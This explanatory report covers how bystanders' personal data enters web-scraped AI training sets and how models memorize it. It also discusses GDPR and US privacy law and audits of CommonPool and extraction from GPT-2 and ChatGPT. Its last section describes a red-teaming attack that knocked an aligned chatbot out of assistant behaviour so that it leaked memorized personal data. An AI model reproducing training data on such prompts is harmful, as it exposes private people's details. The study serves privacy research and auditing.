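# Bystanders' personal data in web-scraped AI training sets: what models memorize, what the law requires and what can be removed

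## How bystanders' personal data gets into training data

Companies and research groups train generative AI models on very large collections of text and images. Most of that material is scraped, meaning copied automatically from websites. It contains a great deal of personal data, which European law defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. Some of these people are public figures, but many are bystanders, whom the developer did not set out to record and who did not offer their data for this use. The main European law on the matter is the EU's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, and most complaints and rulings about bystanders have arisen under it. How much the law can help a bystander depends partly on where the data is when that person asks, because several parties handle it between the web page and the model.

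### From a club's web page to a chatbot's answer

Nuala Tarrant, a fictional example, is treasurer of a rowing club in County Waterford, Ireland. The volunteer who runs the club's website put her name and mobile number on the contact page and in the footer of every other page so parents can ring her about fees. Her face is also visible in the crowd in a regatta photograph that a visitor posted on a personal blog.

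At this point the volunteer can easily delete the number and the blogger can easily take down the photograph, but Nuala can only ask them to. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) distinguish the data subject, whom the data is about, from the data uploader and the site host, and note that the data subject may not know about the upload.

Next, a program called a crawler fetches web pages and follows the links on them to further pages. Some developers run their own crawler, but many start from the archive of Common Crawl, a nonprofit founded in 2007 that releases a new sample of the web about once a month. The sample in Common Crawl's *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* covers 2.20 billion pages from 41.2 million hosts, all fetched within two weeks. Sebastian (2022) listed the organisation's precautions in a post to its mailing list, *Datasheet,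 copyright, or privacy information for Common Crawl?*. The crawler follows only public links, fills in no forms, uses no cookies, obeys robots.txt (a file in which a site owner lists what crawlers should leave alone) and does not try to copy any site completely. These rules keep out pages behind a login, but not the page with Nuala's number, which anyone can open.

From then on, a copy exists that the club cannot change or delete. If the volunteer deletes the number, later crawls will pick up the corrected page, but the old capture remains. Skrenta (2025), Common Crawl's director, writes in *Setting the Record Straight* that staff cannot edit the archive files after publication. They answer a removal request by leaving the web address out of later crawls and hiding it in the public search tools. PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*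 reports that a journalist at The Atlantic checked the dates on the files and found none whose content appeared to have been modified since 2016. Publishers with lawyers are still trying to get material deleted, and Tobitt (2026), in *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*, reports a cease-and-desist letter from their American trade body. Common Crawl (2025) now publishes a list of the legal opt-out requests it has received, because many users of the archive did not know of them, but these requests come from publishers and concern their content. Common Crawl's *Privacy Policy* (2023) covers visitors to its own website and has no provision for people named in the pages it crawls.

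The Mozilla Foundation's *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (2024) explains that Common Crawl deliberately does little to curate its archive, which leaves the filtering to whoever builds the training set. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes how the Allen Institute for AI, a research nonprofit, did this. The institute started with 252.6 billion Common Crawl documents and removed spam, adult sites, very short or very long pages, pages full of symbols or repetition, and pages without English text, which left 38.8 billion. Nuala's page might be removed for being too short, but only by luck, since none of these filters checks for names or phone numbers.

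The institute built a filter for personal data but describes it only for PDF files. Two small language models classified each file, and the staff's rule for what to keep was "is this document type intended for public dissemination?" Under this rule, a conference paper stays and a bank statement is removed, even though both may connect a name with an employer. The filter removed 4.9% of the PDFs. It would presumably have kept a rowing club's newsletter that included the treasurer's phone number.

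Elsewhere, according to *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (2026), curators have mostly skipped this kind of filtering, or have relied on simple pattern matching because running a model over a whole corpus costs too much. What gets removed depends on the list of patterns. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) reports that email addresses and public IP addresses were masked in the public release of FineWeb, Hugging Face's 15-trillion-token dataset, so Nuala's number would stay in. The pipeline in *The German Commons* (2025) also replaces phone, bank account and card numbers. Neither would remove her name, because names are not on either list and have no fixed shape that a pattern could match. Names are also common in web text. In *Detecting Sensitive Personal Information in Japanese Pre-Training Corpora for Large Language Models*, Minamoto, Oda and Kawahara (2026) ran a name-recognition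 model over 2.61 million Japanese web texts and found names in 1.06 million. Among these they identified 1,216 texts with sensitive details about a person, most often medical history (377) or disability (316). The true number is probably higher, because the first pass kept only texts that two small models both flagged.

Curators then remove repeated copies, a step called deduplication, which cut Olmo 3's web pages from 38.7 billion to 9.7 billion. They do this mainly to train more efficiently, but it matters to Nuala because a model is more likely to retain text that appears many times in its training data. Some copies remain. The institute's method for repeated passages looks for strings of 500 bytes or more, so a short footer containing her number could stay on every page of the club's site. FineWeb's curators removed duplicates within each crawl but not across crawls, because they found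 that removing them across crawls did not produce better models. A contact page that went unchanged for years could therefore appear in FineWeb up to 96 times, once for each crawl that included it.

The photograph gets into training data by a different route, which Hong and colleagues describe for DataComp CommonPool, a public collection of 12.8 billion images with captions. The curators took image addresses and captions from Common Crawl and published them as a table. Each user then runs a script that downloads the pictures from the original sites. If the blogger deletes the regatta photograph, later users will not get it, but earlier users keep their copies. The script blurs any face that the curators' software detected, unless the user switches the blurring off. This arrangement also makes it less clear who is responsible for the images. When someone found their leaked medical records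 in LAION-5B, an earlier collection of the same design, one of its makers replied that the hosting website was responsible, since the curators "are not hosting any of these images".

The developer then trains a model on the dataset. It can still drop Nuala's page from the data for its next model, but the current model contains no page to delete, only a very large set of numbers called weights. *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft for public consultation from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), acknowledge that developers cannot easily remove personal data from a trained model. National data protection authorities agree common guidance through the EDPB. The company that runs a chatbot can also use an output filter, which blocks certain answers, such as the club treasurer's number, without changing the model. If the developer has released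 the weights for download, others can run the model without that filter. A chatbot with a search tool may also open the club's page to find the number, in which case the volunteer's deletion does help.

### How a model can store a phone number

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. During training, a program feeds the model a stretch of text, and the model gives a probability to every token that might come next. The program then adjusts the model's weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that did come next. It repeats this across trillions of tokens.

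Most of the gain comes from general patterns. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) contrasts spelling, which follows consistent rules that a large model learns almost perfectly, with a pet's birthday, which no rule predicts. Nuala's mobile number is like the birthday. A model can learn from many contact pages that digits follow "Tel." and that Irish mobile numbers begin with 08, but it cannot work out her remaining digits from anything else. It can predict them well only by storing them, and the training procedure does not distinguish between an adjustment that improves a general pattern and one that stores a particular string.

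A model's probability for a whole string is the product of its probabilities for each token in turn. Suppose seven digits of the number are unpredictable and each is one token. A model that has learned only the general pattern gives each correct digit about a one in ten chance, so it produces the full sequence about once in ten million attempts. A model that gives each correct digit a probability of 0.9 produces the whole sequence in nearly half of its attempts.

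The usual definition of memorization is based on that gap. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) loosely defines memorization as a model assigning unusually high probability to a specific training sequence, which indicates that the weights encode information about it. Extraction is narrower and means prompting the model so that it reproduces the memorized sequence. A model can memorize a string that no prompt reliably brings out, so failing to extract Nuala's number does not prove that the number is absent from the model.

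A model that outputs Nuala's number has not necessarily memorized it. If a user pastes the number into the prompt and asks the model to repeat it, the model will do so whether or not the number was in its training data. Cooper and colleagues therefore compare the probability of a training text with that of similar texts the model cannot have seen, and count as memorized only what exceeds this baseline. *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) distinguishes discoverable memorization, where the tester supplies the exact words that came before the passage in training, from extractable memorization, where any prompt that produces the passage counts. A researcher who already has the club's page can test whether Nuala's number is discoverable, but a stranger who has only her name can get it from the model only if it is extractable.

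*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) found that memorization grows with the size of the model, the number of times a text is repeated in the training data and the length of the prompt. Deduplication addresses the repetition. Without it, a model is more likely to memorize a bystander's details from a footer on every page than from a single line on one page.

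Membership inference is a way to test whether a given text was in the training data. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) explains that most methods rely on the model's prediction error, because models tend to predict text better if they have seen it in training. A tester who already had the club's page could use such a method to estimate whether the developer had trained on it, even if the model never produced the number. The result is a probability, and it doesn't show what the model would reveal to a stranger.

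### Three senses of "incidental"

Incidental capture means recording someone's data as a by-product of collecting something else. People who call such data incidental may mean that the developer did not want it, that the page was not about the person, or that the person did not publish it. Often one of these is true when another is not.

| | Did the developer want this person's data? | Is the page about the person? | Did the person publish it? |
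|---|---|---|---|
| Résumé on a job-seeker's own site | No | Yes | Yes, for employers |
| News report of a trial | Perhaps, if the defendant is famous; hardly, for a witness | Yes for the defendant, no for the witness | No |
| Leaked medical record | No | Yes | No, and against the person's will |

Nuala's number is incidental on all three counts, except that she may have agreed to let the club print it. The job-seeker is also a bystander, because the résumé was meant for employers, not for anyone training a model. Who published the data still has some legal weight, since the EDPB generally regards people who made their own data visible to everyone as more likely to expect others to process it. By that reasoning, the patient has the strongest claim of the three to not having expected it, although the medical record is the least incidental item in the table in the sense that it is entirely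 about the patient. The EDPB's own use of "incidental" depends on the developer's intention and its efforts to keep such data out.

### The GDPR in outline

None of these differences decides whether data is personal. Nuala's number is personal data because it relates to her. "The treasurer of the rowing club" would be too, even without her name, if a reader could readily find out who that is. The GDPR gives its strictest protection to special category data, which includes data on health, religion, ethnic origin, political opinion and sexual orientation, such as a line in the club's race report about the treasurer's chemotherapy. Article 9 prohibits processing such data unless one of a short list of exceptions applies.

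Responsibility lies with the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. A developer that hires a firm to scrape on its instructions is generally the controller for the scraping. If the developer instead uses a dataset that someone else scraped, the EDPB's starting point is that the scraper and the developer are each responsible for their own processing. So Common Crawl's decision to copy the club's page and a developer's decision to train on it need separate justifications.

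Each controller needs one of the legal bases listed in Article 6. Consent is one, but a company that scrapes millions of sites has no practical way to ask for it, and private developers mostly rely on legitimate interest, which allows processing without consent if it is necessary for a lawful aim and the rights of the people concerned do not outweigh that aim. The principle of data minimisation also limits the controller to the personal data it needs for its purpose. In the EDPB's view this does not forbid training on huge volumes of text, but a developer would have to explain why training requires a treasurer's phone number. The principle of accuracy requires personal data to be correct and, where necessary, up to date, and the EDPB applies it to a model's answers as well as to its training data. A chatbot that gave out Nuala's old number, or attached a stranger's number to her name, would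 raise an accuracy problem.

Nuala is entitled to information about how a controller processes her data, although the controller may publish a general notice if writing to everyone would take disproportionate effort. She can ask for access to her data, for correction and for erasure, and she can object to processing based on legitimate interest. But a controller that cannot tell whose data it has need not gather more to find out, so access, correction and erasure may depend on her supplying enough detail to locate her data, which she will only do if she suspects it is in the dataset.

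The GDPR has no general exemption for data that is already public. Article 9 has a limited one for special category data that the person has "manifestly made public", but it would not cover a race report that somebody else wrote. Several American state privacy laws leave publicly available information largely outside their scope. The EDPB says explicitly that neither putting one's data on an open web page nor the absence of a robots.txt file is consent to scraping. Although the club's page was open to everyone, a developer that copies it still needs a legal basis for the line with Nuala's number.

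## What an audit of the CommonPool image dataset found

Developers rarely publish their training data, so outsiders can seldom check how much of it is about bystanders. But anyone can download DataComp CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion captioned images, and Hong and colleagues audited it for personal data.

The curators made CommonPool for academic research on models such as CLIP, which score how well a caption fits a picture. Their documentation warns that the dataset very probably contains sensitive data, and they do not condone training deployed products on it, but they released the table of links under a licence that allows commercial use. By the time of the audit, users had downloaded CommonPool and its smaller subsets 2.2 million times. Hong and colleagues could not determine whether any company had trained a commercial model on it. However, it overlaps heavily with LAION-5B,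 and developers trained Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and Google's Imagen on subsets of LAION-5B.

### How the audit worked

CommonPool's 12.8 billion images are too many to look through, so in April 2025 the team downloaded the "small" version, a random 0.1% sample of 12.8 million image-text pairs, with the default settings. They then ran software that extracts text from images. They had tested four free programs on 100 images they transcribed by hand, and the best recognised only 68% of the words.

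Next they ran Presidio, Microsoft's open-source detector of personal data, over the captions and the text from the images. Presidio combines fixed patterns, for items such as card numbers, with a model that recognises names. It flagged names in 1.3 million captions and in the text of 3.3 million images, but many of its detections were wrong, and it often mislabelled random strings of digits as identity or account numbers. The researchers therefore used its detections only to choose which items to check by hand, and counted an item only after that check.

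This procedure undercounts because it misses words that the text reader could not make out, text in languages other than English, and details that match no pattern or keyword.

### What the sample contained

The researchers found pictures of credit cards with the holder's name and security code, driving licences, passports and US social security numbers. They give no total for these documents because they mainly wanted to know whether the dataset contained such material. One image showed a military document with a social security number. They traced it to a social media account in the same person's name, but CommonPool's copy came from a different image-hosting site, so deleting the original post would not have removed that copy.

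The auditors searched the text in images for keywords that suggested a résumé and found 3,634 candidates they could download. Removing illegible pages and obvious fakes left 805. They then looked up each person online and kept the 168 résumés that matched a LinkedIn profile, Facebook page or news article on at least three details, such as job title, city and graduation year. Of these, 112 gave a physical address, and some mentioned religion, disability or a criminal record. Image hosts belonging to Bing, Pinterest and SlideShare supplied 134 of the 168, so many applicants may not have put these copies online themselves. Some résumés also contained data about other people, including referees' contact details and the birth dates of an applicant's children. An applicant who posts a résumé may accept some exposure, but that does not mean the referees have accepted it too.

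In 142 items, a caption or the text in an image linked a full name to special category data. Of these, 81 concerned race or ethnicity, 42 religion and 22 sexual orientation, with a few items in more than one group. Many of the people named are celebrities for whom the fact is common knowledge, but others are not. One caption named a high school student at a queer event, who had supplied the photograph for a news article. The researchers disguised this caption before publishing it.

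Children's records came mostly from news sites and blogs. They included a child's passport and a photograph of an unconscious child in a hospital bed, with the child's full name and medical condition in the caption. Parents may well have agreed to the article. The researchers also searched sites aimed at children but found much less. A category of sites labelled safe for children contained mostly images of toys and cartoons, and a third of its images came from a forum for radio-controlled models.

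The audit also found personal data in metadata, the hidden labels that cameras attach to image files, which the download script extracts and stores with each image. About 102,000 images in the sample had a location label, and when the team re-read 5,000 of them, 28.6% gave exact coordinates. That suggests about 29,000 images with a precise location in the sample, or around 29 million in the full set. About 6% of the images with coordinates also carried a full name, often in the field for the camera's owner or the artist, so the person exposed may be the photographer rather than someone in the picture.

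### From 168 résumés to "at least 136,000"

The sample is one thousandth of CommonPool and contains 168 résumés, so the estimate for the whole dataset is about 168,000. Another random thousandth would have contained a slightly different number. For rare items in a very large sample, the standard deviation of the count is roughly the square root of the count, here 13. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard deviations either way, from about 143 to 193 résumés in the sample.

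Hong and colleagues give intervals for three quantities, and each additional interval makes it more likely that at least one misses the true value. They therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error among the estimates. With three estimates, the multiplier rises from 1.96 to about 2.39 and the interval widens to about 137 to 199. Multiplying by a thousand gives about 137,000 to 199,000, very close to the published range of 136,000 to 200,000. The paper's headline figure is the bottom of the published range.

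The calculation assumes that the small version is a random sample and that each résumé appears in it independently of the others. The second assumption is not quite true, since 20 of the 168 résumés appeared on more than one image host, so the real uncertainty is probably somewhat larger. The figure is also a count of images, and one person may account for several.

The interval accounts only for sampling error, and the other errors mostly make the estimate too low. The researchers discarded résumés from real applicants who had no matching profile online. If all 805 résumés that passed the first check were genuine, the full set would contain about 805,000. A search of the captions found some 14,000 more candidates, which the team did not have time to check. In April 2025, 21.4% of the links no longer worked, so people who downloaded CommonPool in 2023 probably have more résumés than the audit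 found.

### Why the safeguards missed so much

The curators' main protection was face blurring. They used SCRFD, a free detector, to find faces and stored the position of each face it detected. They knew it missed some. In their own comparison, SCRFD found 90.5% of faces and Amazon's commercial detector, Rekognition, found 93.8%.

Hong and colleagues ran Rekognition on 100,000 random images and manually checked the 1,445 where it detected a face and SCRFD had not. Of these, 854 showed real human faces, 357 showed drawings or cartoons, and 234 showed no face. At that rate, the full set would contain about 109 million such images with real faces, with an interval of 100 to 119 million. This is a minimum, because it leaves out faces that both detectors missed and group photographs in which SCRFD found only some of the faces. Most of the missed faces were smaller than 400 square pixels, about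 20 by 20, and would be hard to recognise. But 52 of the 854 images came with a name, and 48 clearly showed a child under 13. At the same rate, CommonPool would contain about six million images of such children that SCRFD missed.

Face blurring is optional, and it relies on stored face positions that also make it easy to extract the faces. Blurring also doesn't help much when the caption names the person.

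The opt-out tools depend on people knowing that they are in the dataset. Hugging Face, which hosts the table of links, connects it to a search tool from the company Spawning AI that lets people look for their own data and ask for its removal. A person listed as a reference on someone else's résumé has no reason to look there. LAION, the German nonprofit behind LAION-5B, also offered a search site, which is now offline. It was as useful for finding pictures of other people as for finding one's own.

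CommonPool holds only links, so later users can no longer download some of the images. Of the links that failed, 35.4% were dead, and for another 19.0% the site refused the crawler permission. The table still holds the captions, web addresses and face positions for these images, and copies on other hosts remain available. The download script follows a "do not crawl" tag on an individual image but ignores robots.txt, which covers a whole site. Many site owners changed that file after 2022, the date of the last Common Crawl archive used for CommonPool. In *Consent in Crisis* (2024), Longpre, Mahari and colleagues examined 14,000 web domains behind three large text corpora. They found that the share of text on sites whose robots.txt fully barred at least one major AI or archive crawler rose from about 1% in mid-2023 to between 5% and 7% in April 2024. One site that now shows a login page supplied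 0.4% of the CommonPool sample, which would be about 50 million images in the full set.

According to Biometric Update's *Private medical record photos spotted in biometrics training dataset*, a California artist known as Lapine found two photographs of herself in LAION-5B, taken after medical procedures nearly a decade earlier. She was told that the hosting website was responsible. The website did hold the files, but deleting the entry from LAION-5B's table would have stopped later users from downloading the photographs through the dataset, even if the website did nothing.

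LAION has since shown that it can delete entries. It withdrew the dataset in December 2023, after a researcher found child sexual abuse material in it, and in August 2024 released a version without the links to that material. Common Crawl, which supplied LAION's data, also put the duty elsewhere. Its director told the Associated Press that LAION was responsible for filtering what it took, according to a Fortune (2024) article on children's photographs in LAION-5B. A bystander may therefore have to approach the website, the curators and every developer who has already downloaded the pictures.

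### What detectors find in text, and what they miss

CommonPool's curators did not run a detector over the captions to remove details such as email addresses. Curators of text corpora do this more often, and audits of text give some idea of how well it works. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* examined the Pile, a public collection of 383 billion tokens, using improved patterns for email addresses, IP addresses and North American phone numbers. The researchers checked 1,750 detections by hand to estimate how many of all the detections were real.

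| Type of data in the Pile | Detections | Estimated real | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 16.4 million | 12.6 million | 77% |
| IP addresses | 7.8 million | 4.4 million | 57% |
| Phone numbers | 1.28 million | 278,000 | 22% |
| Phone numbers with the +1 country code | 172,000 | 29,000 | 17% |

Phone number detection was inaccurate because many other numbers have ten digits. One false detection was 2147483647, a number common in computer code that begins with a Dallas area code. The study measured precision (the share of detections that are correct) but not recall (the share of real items that the detector finds), because measuring recall would require people to read whole documents looking for items the detector missed. Nuala's Irish mobile number would not appear in the table because the patterns cover only US and Canadian numbers.

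Sensitive facts are harder to detect than numbers, partly because they are rare. Suppose one text in a thousand contains a sensitive fact about a named person, and a detector catches 95% of these while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. In a million texts it will flag 950 correctly and 9,990 wrongly, so fewer than one flag in ten will be right. When Minamoto and colleagues checked a sample of flags on Japanese web texts, 11% of one small language model's flags were right and 32% of another's. Keeping only texts that both models flagged, one of them with high confidence, raised the share of correct flags to 55%. They then trained a faster classifier, which scored above 95% on a test set in which one text in ten was sensitive. It did noticeably worse on ordinary web text, where sensitive texts are far rarer.

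Newer detectors have the same weak point. In 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that marks eight kinds of personal data in text. *OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026), an independent evaluation on 32 datasets in 14 languages, found that the model detected email addresses best, followed by phone numbers, account numbers and postal addresses, and was worst at personal names. Data with a more regular form was easier to detect. Names are also the most common kind of personal data on the web. Minamoto and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which names made up 97.3% of what Presidio detected in C4, a large web corpus, and 96.1% in the Pile.

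Published accuracy figures also depend on how well the test data was labelled. In its model card for Privacy Filter, OpenAI (2026) reports that many of the model's apparent mistakes on one benchmark were labelling errors. Some real personal data had no label, and some placeholder text was labelled as personal, so the company published corrected scores alongside the original ones.

Curators can therefore remove the data that is easiest to recognise, but much of the rest stays in. The multilingual corpus FineWeb-2 gets the same masking as FineWeb, and *EngGPT2* (2026) notes that FineWeb-2's curators offer an opt-out form because names and phone numbers may remain. A sentence about the treasurer's chemotherapy in a race report contains nothing that such a filter looks for. Filtering is still worth doing, and the EDPB expects it in its draft guidelines. However, Hong and colleagues point to evidence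 that removing some personal data can make a model more likely to memorize what is left.

### The "publicly available" exemption

Whether the law protects the people in CommonPool is less clear in California and Oregon than in Europe, because both states' privacy laws exclude "publicly available" information from their definition of personal data. If the exclusion covers a photograph, the person in it has no right under these laws to have a company delete it.

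California originally limited the exclusion to government records. Amendments that took effect in 2023 extended it to information that a business has "a reasonable basis to believe" the person lawfully made available to the general public, and to information from widely distributed media. The exclusion does not cover what someone shared with a restricted audience, or biometric data that a business collected without the person's knowledge. Oregon's law, in force since July 2024, uses a similar test. California's law applies to for-profit businesses above certain thresholds, so it probably doesn't apply to the academic team that compiled CommonPool, though it could apply to a large company that trained on the dataset. Oregon's law has no revenue threshold and also covers many nonprofits.

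Hong and colleagues argue that the exclusion cannot cover CommonPool as a whole. It depends on who published the data and for whom, and copying billions of items with a crawler establishes neither. A crawler cannot distinguish a blog post meant for everyone from a leaked record or a picture that somebody else uploaded, so a company that relies on one has no reasonable basis for believing that the people concerned made the data public. Hong and colleagues interpret "widely distributed media" as things like news reports, not every page that a search engine can find.

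The argument is strongest for particular items. If Nuala's club were in Oregon, she could argue that the volunteer had published her number, and a developer would have to argue that a club website counts as widely distributed media or that she had agreed to the listing. A leaked medical photograph was never lawfully made public. A job-seeker who posts a résumé on an open page has a much weaker argument, though a referee named in it has a stronger one than the job-seeker.

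It is less certain that the argument defeats the exclusion for the whole dataset. Hong and colleagues concede that the exclusion could exempt large parts of CommonPool, such as news images and unrestricted social media posts. Much depends on whether a business needs a reasonable basis for each item or can rely on a general one, for instance that the page was open to anyone without a login. The statutory phrases they quote do not settle this. They also propose an amendment under which the exclusion would not cover data from large-scale scraping unless the developer can show that the person intended unrestricted reuse. The amendment would be less necessary if the current wording clearly had that effect.

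Supporters of a broad exemption think the law should regulate what models produce and leave training data alone. Castro (2026) argues for this position in *How Rules for Publicly Available Data Are Shaping the Future of AI*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours light regulation. He says that a model trained only on licensed archives would handle dialects, informal language and niche subjects badly, and that strict rules push development to more permissive countries. As evidence, he counts 40 notable foundation models from the United States, 15 from China and three from the EU, though he allows that data access is only one possible reason for the gap. He also cites a federal appeals court's conclusion that scraping public LinkedIn profiles probably does not violate the main US computer-crime statute. That ruling concerns access to a computer system and does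 not settle what a company owes the people in the profiles.

Castro would give developers a safe harbour if they respect robots.txt, filter out sensitive personal data with automated tools and describe their training data in general terms. They would also be responsible for models that disclose non-public personal data. This would be easier to enforce than a rule about billions of scraped items, and it would help Lapine if a model reproduced her photographs. It would help Nuala less, because the volunteer, not Nuala, decides what robots.txt says, the filter would probably miss her name, and her number is already public. Castro gives Presidio as an example of a suitable filter, but Hong and colleagues found its detections too unreliable to count without checking. Rules about output would also not cover the dataset itself, which anyone can download and search without using a model.

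### Presence in a dataset and retention by a model

Castro's position relies partly on the claim that models learn statistical relationships and do not store documents in a retrievable form. The CommonPool audit cannot test this claim because it examined only the data, not a model trained on it. Hong and colleagues say that a model will not necessarily leak personal data found in its training set. The figure of 136,000 résumés is an estimate of what developers may have trained on, and nobody knows how many of those résumés any model could reproduce.

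Different models also retain training data in different ways. A model like CLIP, which does not generate images, may still learn to connect a face with a name, as researchers have shown for celebrities. Image generators can reproduce training pictures. Hong and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers recovered more than a thousand training images from several such models, in some cases by entering the original caption. These experiments show that retention happens, but a thousand images out of billions is little basis for estimating the risk to any one person. Repetition in the training data raises that risk, so résumés copied by several image hosts are a concern.

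For text, *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* measured both whether personal data was in a training set and whether models had memorized those same items. The researchers tested Pythia, a family of open models trained on the Pile, on 483 pieces of personal data that they had confirmed by hand in that corpus. They gave each model up to 80 tokens of the text that came before an item and checked whether it continued with the item exactly. The largest model they tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, reproduced 13.6% of the items, and the smallest, with 160 million, reproduced 2.7%. The largest reproduced about 20% of the email addresses, some of which it may have guessed from a name earlier in the text, but only 3% to 5% of the phone numbers. These rates cover memorization that can be found by prompting with the original text, and a stranger who knows only a person's name would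 probably get less.

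## Extracting training data from GPT-2 and ChatGPT

The researchers who tested Pythia took their prompts from its training data. Two earlier studies tested what an outsider could extract without access to a model's training data. They recovered real people's contact details from both GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and ChatGPT.

### GPT-2

In 2020 many researchers assumed that large language models memorized very little, because the models predicted their training data hardly better than new text. GPT-2's error was only about 10% smaller on its training data. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that this figure is an average, which can hide a few passages that the model predicts far better than the rest.

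The researchers chose GPT-2 partly to limit harm, because the model was public and OpenAI had built its 40 GB of training text from web pages linked on Reddit. OpenAI had never released the dataset itself, so the researchers could not use it to design their prompts.

The researchers generated 600,000 samples of 256 tokens each, a third of them starting from a few words of unrelated web text. Working out which samples were copies of training data was harder. A high probability was a poor guide, because GPT-2 also gives high probability to very common text, such as software licences, and to repeated phrases. The researchers therefore compared GPT-2's probability for a text with a second measure of how predictable it was, such as how far a compression program could shrink it. If GPT-2 gives a high probability to text that hardly compresses, it has probably memorized that text.

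The researchers used six measures of this kind on three sets of samples and took 100 candidates from each combination, 1,800 in all. One of them searched Google for an exact match to each candidate, and OpenAI then checked the candidates against the original training data. These checks confirmed 604 candidates (33.5%) as memorized. The share ranged from 3% to 67% across the combinations.

Of the 604 passages, 46 named individuals outside the news and 32 gave contact details, half for businesses and half for private individuals. A passage could be in both groups, so between 46 and 78 passages (8% to 13%) contained at least one of the two. The share containing personal data as the GDPR defines it is probably higher, because the count of named individuals leaves out people named in national and international news, the largest category with 109 passages.

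One passage gave a person's full name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number, which were online as contact details for a software project. Another contained the usernames of six people in a chat that appeared in a single training document. GPT-2 also reproduced some content that was no longer online. In some samples GPT-2 joined unrelated passages. One sample was a news report about a real 2013 murder, but it named a victim of the 2016 Orlando nightclub shooting as the killer.

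The researchers also tested how often a text must be repeated before a model memorizes it, using 13 Reddit links that one training document listed repeatedly. In 10,000 attempts, the largest GPT-2 reproduced every link that occurred at least 33 times and none that occurred 17 times or fewer. The smallest version reproduced none. A phone number in a website's footer can easily occur 33 times, but this threshold comes from 13 links and one old model and may not hold for other texts or models.

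### Discoverable and extractable memorization

In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) compared two kinds of memorization. Memorized text is discoverable if the model reproduces it when a tester supplies the original preceding text, and extractable if an outsider without the training data can find a prompt that produces it. Earlier tests had found that many models discoverably memorized about 1% of their training data, but confirmed extractions from GPT-2 were only about 0.00001% of its data. The gap meant either that extraction was very hard or that researchers had been extracting far more than they could verify.

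To find out which, the team tested nine open models with public training data. They prompted each model with short random fragments of Wikipedia, collected a billion tokens of output and used a program to search the training data for every 50-token stretch of it, or about 38 words. They chose that length by comparing the training data with news articles written after its collection. Apart from direct quotations, they found no overlap longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled this to be safe.

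Each model produced between about 365,000 and 2.9 million different copied sequences. Extraction had therefore been working better than anyone could show, mainly because the output was hard to check.

For GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, the team could compare both kinds of memorization on the same passages.

| | Discoverable | Not discoverable |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted | 1,799 | 618 |
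| Not extracted | 3,211 | 11,019 |

The model also produced a little over a third of the discoverable passages in response to random prompts. It produced the 618 passages in the top right even though the test with the original text had missed them, probably because that test looked only at the model's single most likely continuation. A developer who tests only for discoverable memorization will miss some of what outsiders can extract. These proportions do not apply to training data in general, because the passages vary in how often they are repeated in the training data and 30% of them were discoverable, compared with the usual 1%.

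*On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) tested the same model but counted only personal data. GPT-J's training data includes the emails of staff at Enron, a US energy company that collapsed in 2001. The researchers sent the model 5,000 prompts that named nobody, and its replies contained on average 374 different email addresses from the Enron emails. They counted only addresses they found in the training data, because a model asked to continue a sentence about an email will nearly always write something that looks like an address.

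Nasr and colleagues also found that deduplication helped less than expected. They compared two versions of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, one of them trained on deduplicated data. Copied text made up 0.60% of the deduplicated version's output and 0.55% of the other's, and the estimated total of memorized text was almost the same. The researchers think the deduplication was too coarse and left repeated passages in otherwise different documents.

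### Why ChatGPT looked safe

When Nasr and colleagues first tried random prompts on gpt-3.5-turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT, it seemed to have memorized almost nothing. Copied sequences made up only 0.02% of its output, compared with 0.85% for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a related OpenAI model not built for conversation.

The difference comes from alignment, the further training that turns a model for continuing text into an assistant that answers questions and declines some requests. A chatbot rarely continues a fragment of a web page because it responds to it as a message. Developers may also train it to refuse requests for training data.

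The researchers then found that one odd but harmless-looking request eventually made the model stop behaving like an assistant. It began to produce text resembling raw web pages, some of it copied from its training data. It output copied text about 150 times as often as when it behaved normally. For $200 in fees, the team recovered more than 10,000 different passages, the longest over 4,000 characters.

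OpenAI has not published ChatGPT's training data, so the team combined four public web datasets, including the Pile, into a 9-terabyte collection and searched it for ChatGPT's outputs. The result is an undercount. When the team searched Google by hand for 494 of the outputs, they found 150 online, but only 70 were in the collection.

They labelled the personal data in 15,000 outputs. Fixed patterns picked out phone and fax numbers, email addresses and postal addresses, and a language model picked out names, birthdays, social media handles and web addresses. They then searched the collection for each item. Of the 15,000 outputs, 16.9% contained memorized personal data. Of the outputs that appeared to contain personal data, 85.8% contained real items and the rest only invented ones.

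The 16.9% is a share of outputs, so it gives little indication of how many people were affected. It corresponds to about 2,500 outputs, yet the paper attributes the personal data to "dozens of individuals". Many of the outputs may have contained only web addresses or company details, or repeated the same people's details. The check is also less reliable for short items. A 50-token match is almost certainly a copy, but a common name will appear somewhere in 9 terabytes of text whether or not the model memorized anything about anyone with that name.

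The team also tested whether alignment had removed the memorized passages or only made them harder to extract. They took the 1,000 longest extracted passages, gave the chat and instruct models all but the last 50 tokens of each, and asked for the rest. The chat model completed 3.5% exactly, although it had already produced every passage in response to the odd request. The instruct model completed 75%. Since both models had memorized the same passages, the researchers concluded that the passages came from the original training on web text, which lasts far longer than alignment and causes memorization that alignment does not erase.

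A developer who ran the standard test on the finished chatbot would therefore have seen almost no memorization. A companion post, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, recommends testing the model both before and after alignment. Outsiders usually cannot do this, because companies rarely release the earlier version.

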